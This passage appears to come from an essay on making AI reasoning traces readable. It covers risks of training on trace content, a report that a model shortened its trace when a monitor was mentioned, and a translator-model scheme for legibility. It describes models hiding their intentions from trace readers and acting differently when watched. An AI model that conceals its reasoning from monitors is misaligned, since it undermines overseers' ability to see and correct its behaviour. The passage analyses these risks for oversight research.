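Directly rewarding readable traces carries a similar risk. Davies and Bearman warn that penalising particular content in a trace can teach a model to hide its intentions while its behaviour stays the same. If graders prefer mathematical traces that go straight to the answer, training could remove remarks such as "That cannot be right", which showed readers of the unit distance trace that the model had doubted a promising idea. Such doubts might still affect the search without appearing in the text.

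Telling a model that someone will read its trace can change what it writes. Gizmodo quotes OpenAI's finding that, in one test of GPT-6 Astra, mentioning a monitor could lead the model to shorten its trace disproportionately. A company that plans to publish a trace would therefore do better not to say so in the prompt.

One way to avoid these problems is to have a separate model write for readers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* proposes training one model to find correct solutions and a second, a "translator", to rewrite them in a form that is easier to check. The first model then doesn't have to give up accuracy to make its trace readable.

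Translation suits proofs well, because a reader can check the translated proof without seeing the original. A translated trace is a report of what another model did, so a reader needs the raw text to check it.
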